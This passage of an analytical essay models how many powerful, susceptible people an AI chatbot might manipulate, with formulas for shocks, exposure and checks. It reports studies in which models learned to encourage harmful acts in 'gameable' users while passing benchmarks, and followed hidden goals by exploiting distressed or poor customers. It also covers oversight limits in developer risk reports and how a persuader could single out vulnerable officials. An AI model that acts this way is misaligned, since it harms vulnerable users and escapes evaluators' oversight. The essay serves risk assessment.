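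Whether people in power are easier or harder to manipulate than others depends on what helps people resist persuasion and on whether institutions reward it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI system argued with participants about questions in physics, logic and probability. People who rated themselves as experts in these subjects did not resist better, and in probability they did slightly worse. People with a higher "need for cognition", a disposition to enjoy hard thinking, were persuaded less, by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation.

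*r* should fall below 1 if employers and voters favour people who like to think things through, but it may not if they mostly reward knowledge of a subject. The effect is also modest, and the experiment asked people to reconsider an answer, not to do anything dangerous.

### Crises that strike anyone

The bell-curve model treats susceptibility as something people have more or less of, like height. But people also become susceptible because something happens to them. Suppose that a share *q* of susceptible episodes comes from shocks, such as bereavement, that strike everyone equally. In those episodes *r* is 1. In the remaining episodes, *r* takes some other value, which depends on people's lasting traits. Then:

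*r* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × (*r* for lasting traits)

*r* cannot fall below *q*, however small the second part becomes. A correlation of −0.2 on its own gives an *r* of about 0.02 at 1 in 100,000. In the example with 1.2 billion users, the expected number of people is then 0.18, and the chance of at least one is 17%. If a tenth of episodes come from shocks, *r* rises to 0.12, the expected number to 1.0 and the chance to 63%. If three-tenths do, *r* is 0.32, the expected number is 2.6 and the chance is 93%.

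A society that is very good at promoting sensible people can still lose most of the protection this provides if a small share of vulnerability to manipulation comes from bad luck. Much of the danger could then come from sensible people who are going through a terrible month, and better selection would do little to reduce it.

Nobody has measured *q*. The NASD study of fraud gives a rough idea of *q* for one kind of susceptibility. In it, 35% of lottery-fraud victims had lost a spouse or partner, compared with 9% of non-victims. If bereavement caused the whole difference, about 29% of the victims would not have fallen for the fraud without it. (If 29% were victims because of a bereavement and 9% of the other 71% happened to be bereaved, the total would be about 35%.) The 29% is probably too high, because the lottery victims were also older, and older people are more often widowed.

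*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that vulnerability is "not necessarily a fixed user characteristic". People's compliance with a manipulative model depended on how it framed its message, and appeals to authority and emotion worked best. Some effects lasted at least a week, and people recovered less after repeated exposure. But the experiments varied the message, not the events in participants' lives, so they don't show that shocks cause much of people's susceptibility.

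The assumption that shocks affect everyone equally is also doubtful. Rich and powerful people can get a doctor quickly, and many have staff who notice when something is wrong. But they may also sleep less and have fewer people to confide in. If well-placed people were half as likely as others to become susceptible after a shock, the floor would be *q* ÷ 2. Institutions can get below the floor only by acting after the shock, as the American nuclear weapons programme does when it suspends someone during a family crisis.

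### Exposure and checks

A susceptible and powerful person who never discusses anything important with a chatbot is in no danger from it. Two more factors turn a count of people into a count of harmful acts:

expected harmful acts = *N* × *P(S)* × *P(L)* × *r* × *E* × *C*

Here *E* is the share of susceptible, well-placed people whose conversations lead them to decide to commit the harmful act, and *C* is the share of those decisions that get past the checks.

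Anthropic's August 2026 risk report similarly divides the danger from the company's models into the probability that a misaligned behaviour occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts this as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the parts. The objection applies equally to the formula above, which is mainly useful for showing which unknown matters most and what a developer who makes a claim about one unknown must also believe about the others.

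Using averages for all users or all employees as *E* and *C* can greatly understate the risk. Suppose that a tenth of the 8.4 people in the example are persuaded, and that checks stop 99% of harmful decisions by ordinary employees. Applying that rate to these people gives an expected 8.4 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0084 harmful acts, or about a 0.8% chance of at least one. But people at this level are often the boss of whoever is checking. If half of their harmful decisions get through, as most of Hanes's wires did, the expected number is 50 times higher, at 0.42, and the chance is 34%.

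People with more leverage can also face stronger checks. A technician who handles nuclear weapons could do far more damage than a shop manager, but far more people are watching the technician. In such cases, an average would overstate the risk. Whether an average is too high or too low depends on the kind of power, so a single figure for *C* is hard to defend.

A developer who measures exposure, *E*, among all users or all officials will probably also get too low a number, because *E* has to describe susceptible people in powerful positions. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations that had at least moderate potential to mislead the user or lead them to act against their own values. Signs that this had happened became more common as the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment and dependence increased. The conversations of the people most likely to be affected therefore probably differ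 from the average.

At least one developer already relies on a claim about officials' exposure to AI when it assesses risk. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers a model that uses its access to decision-makers to steer a major government. It expects the model would have to choose carefully what to show officials and their advisers over many interactions. After AI companies, it sees governments as the source of most of the remaining risk from sabotage by its models.

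Anthropic's main defence is that the model has no consistent tendency to do this. It also says that governments, especially legislatures, are slow to adopt new technology, which it counts as a moderate mitigating factor. It rates monitoring as only a weak factor because Anthropic cannot see much of what outside users do. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the August report still relies on outside use being smaller in volume and more conservative than Anthropic's own.

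The February report's conclusions depend on no major government relying on Claude so heavily that the model could greatly influence high-stakes decisions. According to the report, credible evidence that any language model had such a role in a government that uses Claude would cast doubt on those conclusions. The false report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship comes close to such evidence. It involved one analyst's misuse of a chatbot, not heavy reliance by a government, but it did influence a high-stakes decision.

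### Why a few people can dominate the total

So far, everyone above the threshold has counted equally, but some of them could do a thousand times as much harm as others. Suppose there are three groups of users. The figures for the most harm each person could do are invented, and *P(S)* is 0.07% and *r* is 1 throughout.

| People in the group | Worst harm per person | Expected number susceptible | Expected harm if all of them did their worst |
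|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | $1 million | 840 | $0.84 billion |
| 12,000 | $1 billion | 8.4 | $8.4 billion |
| 120 | $1 trillion | 0.084 | $84 billion |

The 120 most powerful people account for 90% of the estimated risk, although in most weeks none of them is susceptible. A smaller, more powerful group adds more risk than a larger one whenever the possible harm per person rises by a greater factor than the number of people falls. Here, with each step up to a more powerful group, the harm rises a thousandfold and the number of people falls a hundredfold.

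An average *r* for all well-placed people is close to useless, because the estimate depends almost entirely on *r* in the smallest group. If *r* were 0.01 for those 120 people and still 1 for the rest, the 120 people's share of the total would drop to about 8%. No survey could distinguish an *r* of 1 from an *r* of 0.01 in a group of 120, because the expected number of susceptible people is below one in both cases.

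However, 120 people are few enough to consider individually. Instead of estimating a ratio, someone could list the posts and check whether each holder can act alone, who would notice a change in the holder, and what kind of AI system the office uses. A president's authority to order a nuclear strike would be near the top of any such list, and the danger it poses has little to do with how common psychosis is in the population.

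### New people every week

The 0.07% covers a single week. If the same people showed signs all year, the example would have 8.4 susceptible, well-placed people at an *r* of 1. If a new group showed signs every week, there would be about 430 over the year. Even at an *r* of 0.01, a new group every week would mean about 4.3 such people and a 99% chance of at least one.

Low turnover probably goes with a low *r*, and high turnover with a higher one, because temporary crises can affect almost anyone, including people in power. A low estimate of one should therefore usually come with a low estimate of the other, and the combination of low turnover and a high *r* is rather unlikely. Short episodes give a persuader less time, which matters if the act takes months of preparation but hardly matters if it takes a minute.

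### Acting through other people

The formula counts only people who have power themselves. Suppose that each of the 12,000 well-placed users has 20 people close enough to influence them or act in their name, such as a spouse, an adult child or an assistant. If those 240,000 people use the chatbot and are as susceptible as anyone else, about 168 are susceptible in a given week. If one in 100 of these could bring about the harmful act, the expected number is 1.7, twice the 0.84 that the formula gives at an *r* of 0.1. The 20 and the one in 100 are guesses, but relatives don't go through vetting, and career success doesn't select them for good judgment.

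Employees can also do harm through an institution's power without holding that power themselves, as the analyst behind the false report about the ship nearly did.

Susceptible people could also pool their money. If each of the 840,000 gave $1,000 to the same cause, it would have $840 million, nearly 18 times what Hanes took from his bank. No well-placed person would need to be susceptible, so *r* would be irrelevant. Someone would still have to collect and spend the money, and banks and police have some experience detecting this. Pooling money would be slower and more visible than persuading one official, so Google's argument that society has time to respond applies better here.

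### Systems that choose whom to influence

All these calculations assume that a chatbot treats its users alike. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to treat them differently. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users, much as a company might train on thumbs-up ratings. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. A minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", approved when the chatbot encouraged them, while the others approved when it gave sound advice.

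When only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information, and encouraged them while advising everyone else properly. In the main experiment, that information implied that the gameable users were gullible, but the result held without such hints. Training did not change the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on these averages would have missed the problem. Adding ordinary safety training improved models' scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

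The users were simulated, and the researchers built the reward for bad advice into the experiment. There is some sign that real users create a similar incentive. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave more thumbs-up than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

Later models can single people out without such training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 language models as customer service assistants. They recorded which of two options each model recommended by default, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one example, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without instructions, the assistant recommended the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a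 reason to take it.

To test whether the models targeted vulnerable customers, the researchers wrote pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as "I feel very anxious about this" and "I feel calm about this". They measured how much more often the hidden goal led the model to use the customer's situation as leverage when the customer was vulnerable. Among nine openly available models, the difference was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. 14 of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 of them exploited distress or money trouble to do so.

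The models exploited customers who said they did not understand the subject 3.4 points less than those who said they did. This does not fit well with the idea that expertise protects people, and it resembles the way fraudsters praised their victims' knowledge. But Jiang and colleagues measured only what the models wrote in a single reply, not whether a customer would have followed the advice. Two of OpenAI's models showed no significant targeting of vulnerable people. One of these, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, so making models more capable does not inevitably produce this behaviour.

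In both experiments, the models selected for weakness, not power. Finding powerful people may be easier than finding susceptible ones, since many users mention their jobs. If a persuader could identify the 12,000 well-placed users in the example, it could then apply a rough test for susceptibility that catches 90% of susceptible people and wrongly flags 1% of the others. At an *r* of 1, the test would flag about 128 people, of whom seven or eight would be susceptible. Without the test, the persuader would have to approach about 1,400 well-placed people for each susceptible one, and some of them would probably report the attempt.

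If *r* were 0.1, about 121 people would be flagged, and probably at most one of them would be susceptible. A low *r* therefore still protects people against a selective persuader. But selection removes much of the safety that came from the persuader having to search, and it may leave no trace in the average user's conversations.

### What a safety case would have to show

A developer who wants to argue in a safety case that susceptible people lack power must first set a threshold. The first table of worked numbers shows that this claim is false for any threshold of 1 in 1,000 or lower.

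The developer could try to show that *r* is low at that threshold, but counting cases won't be enough for very powerful people. To show with 95% confidence that *r* is below 0.1 at 1 in 100,000, researchers would need about three million susceptible people with known occupations, none of them well-placed. The example contains less than a third of that number. If researchers instead examined all 12,000 well-placed users in one week and found nobody susceptible, they could only rule out an *r* above about 0.36. To support a lower figure, the developer would have to use a model such as the bell curve, defend its shape, and say how many episodes come from shocks.

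Keeping the risk low therefore depends mostly on exposure and checks. Suppose that every completed act would be a catastrophe and that the limit is 0.1%. In the example, 8.4 × *r* × *E* × *C* must then stay below about 0.001. For a single week, if *r* and *E* are both 0.1, checks may let through no more than one harmful decision in 84. If new people became susceptible every week for a year, checks could let through only about one in 4,300.

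To assess exposure, the developer would need evidence about the offices that matter, including the aides who write for them, and a way to notice when use there becomes long, private or emotional. It would also have to test whether its model treats vulnerable people differently, since a good average score would not reveal this. If the developer published a list of findings that would invalidate the claim, like the one in Anthropic's February report, outsiders could see when the claim was no longer true.

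To assess the checks, the developer would have to establish who else must agree to each harmful act. Those people should not work for the person they are checking, and they should look at the original evidence rather than a summary from the same model. Where an act needs nobody's agreement, as when Slater passed on what he had heard in a briefing, *C* is 1 and the case has to rest entirely on *r* and exposure.
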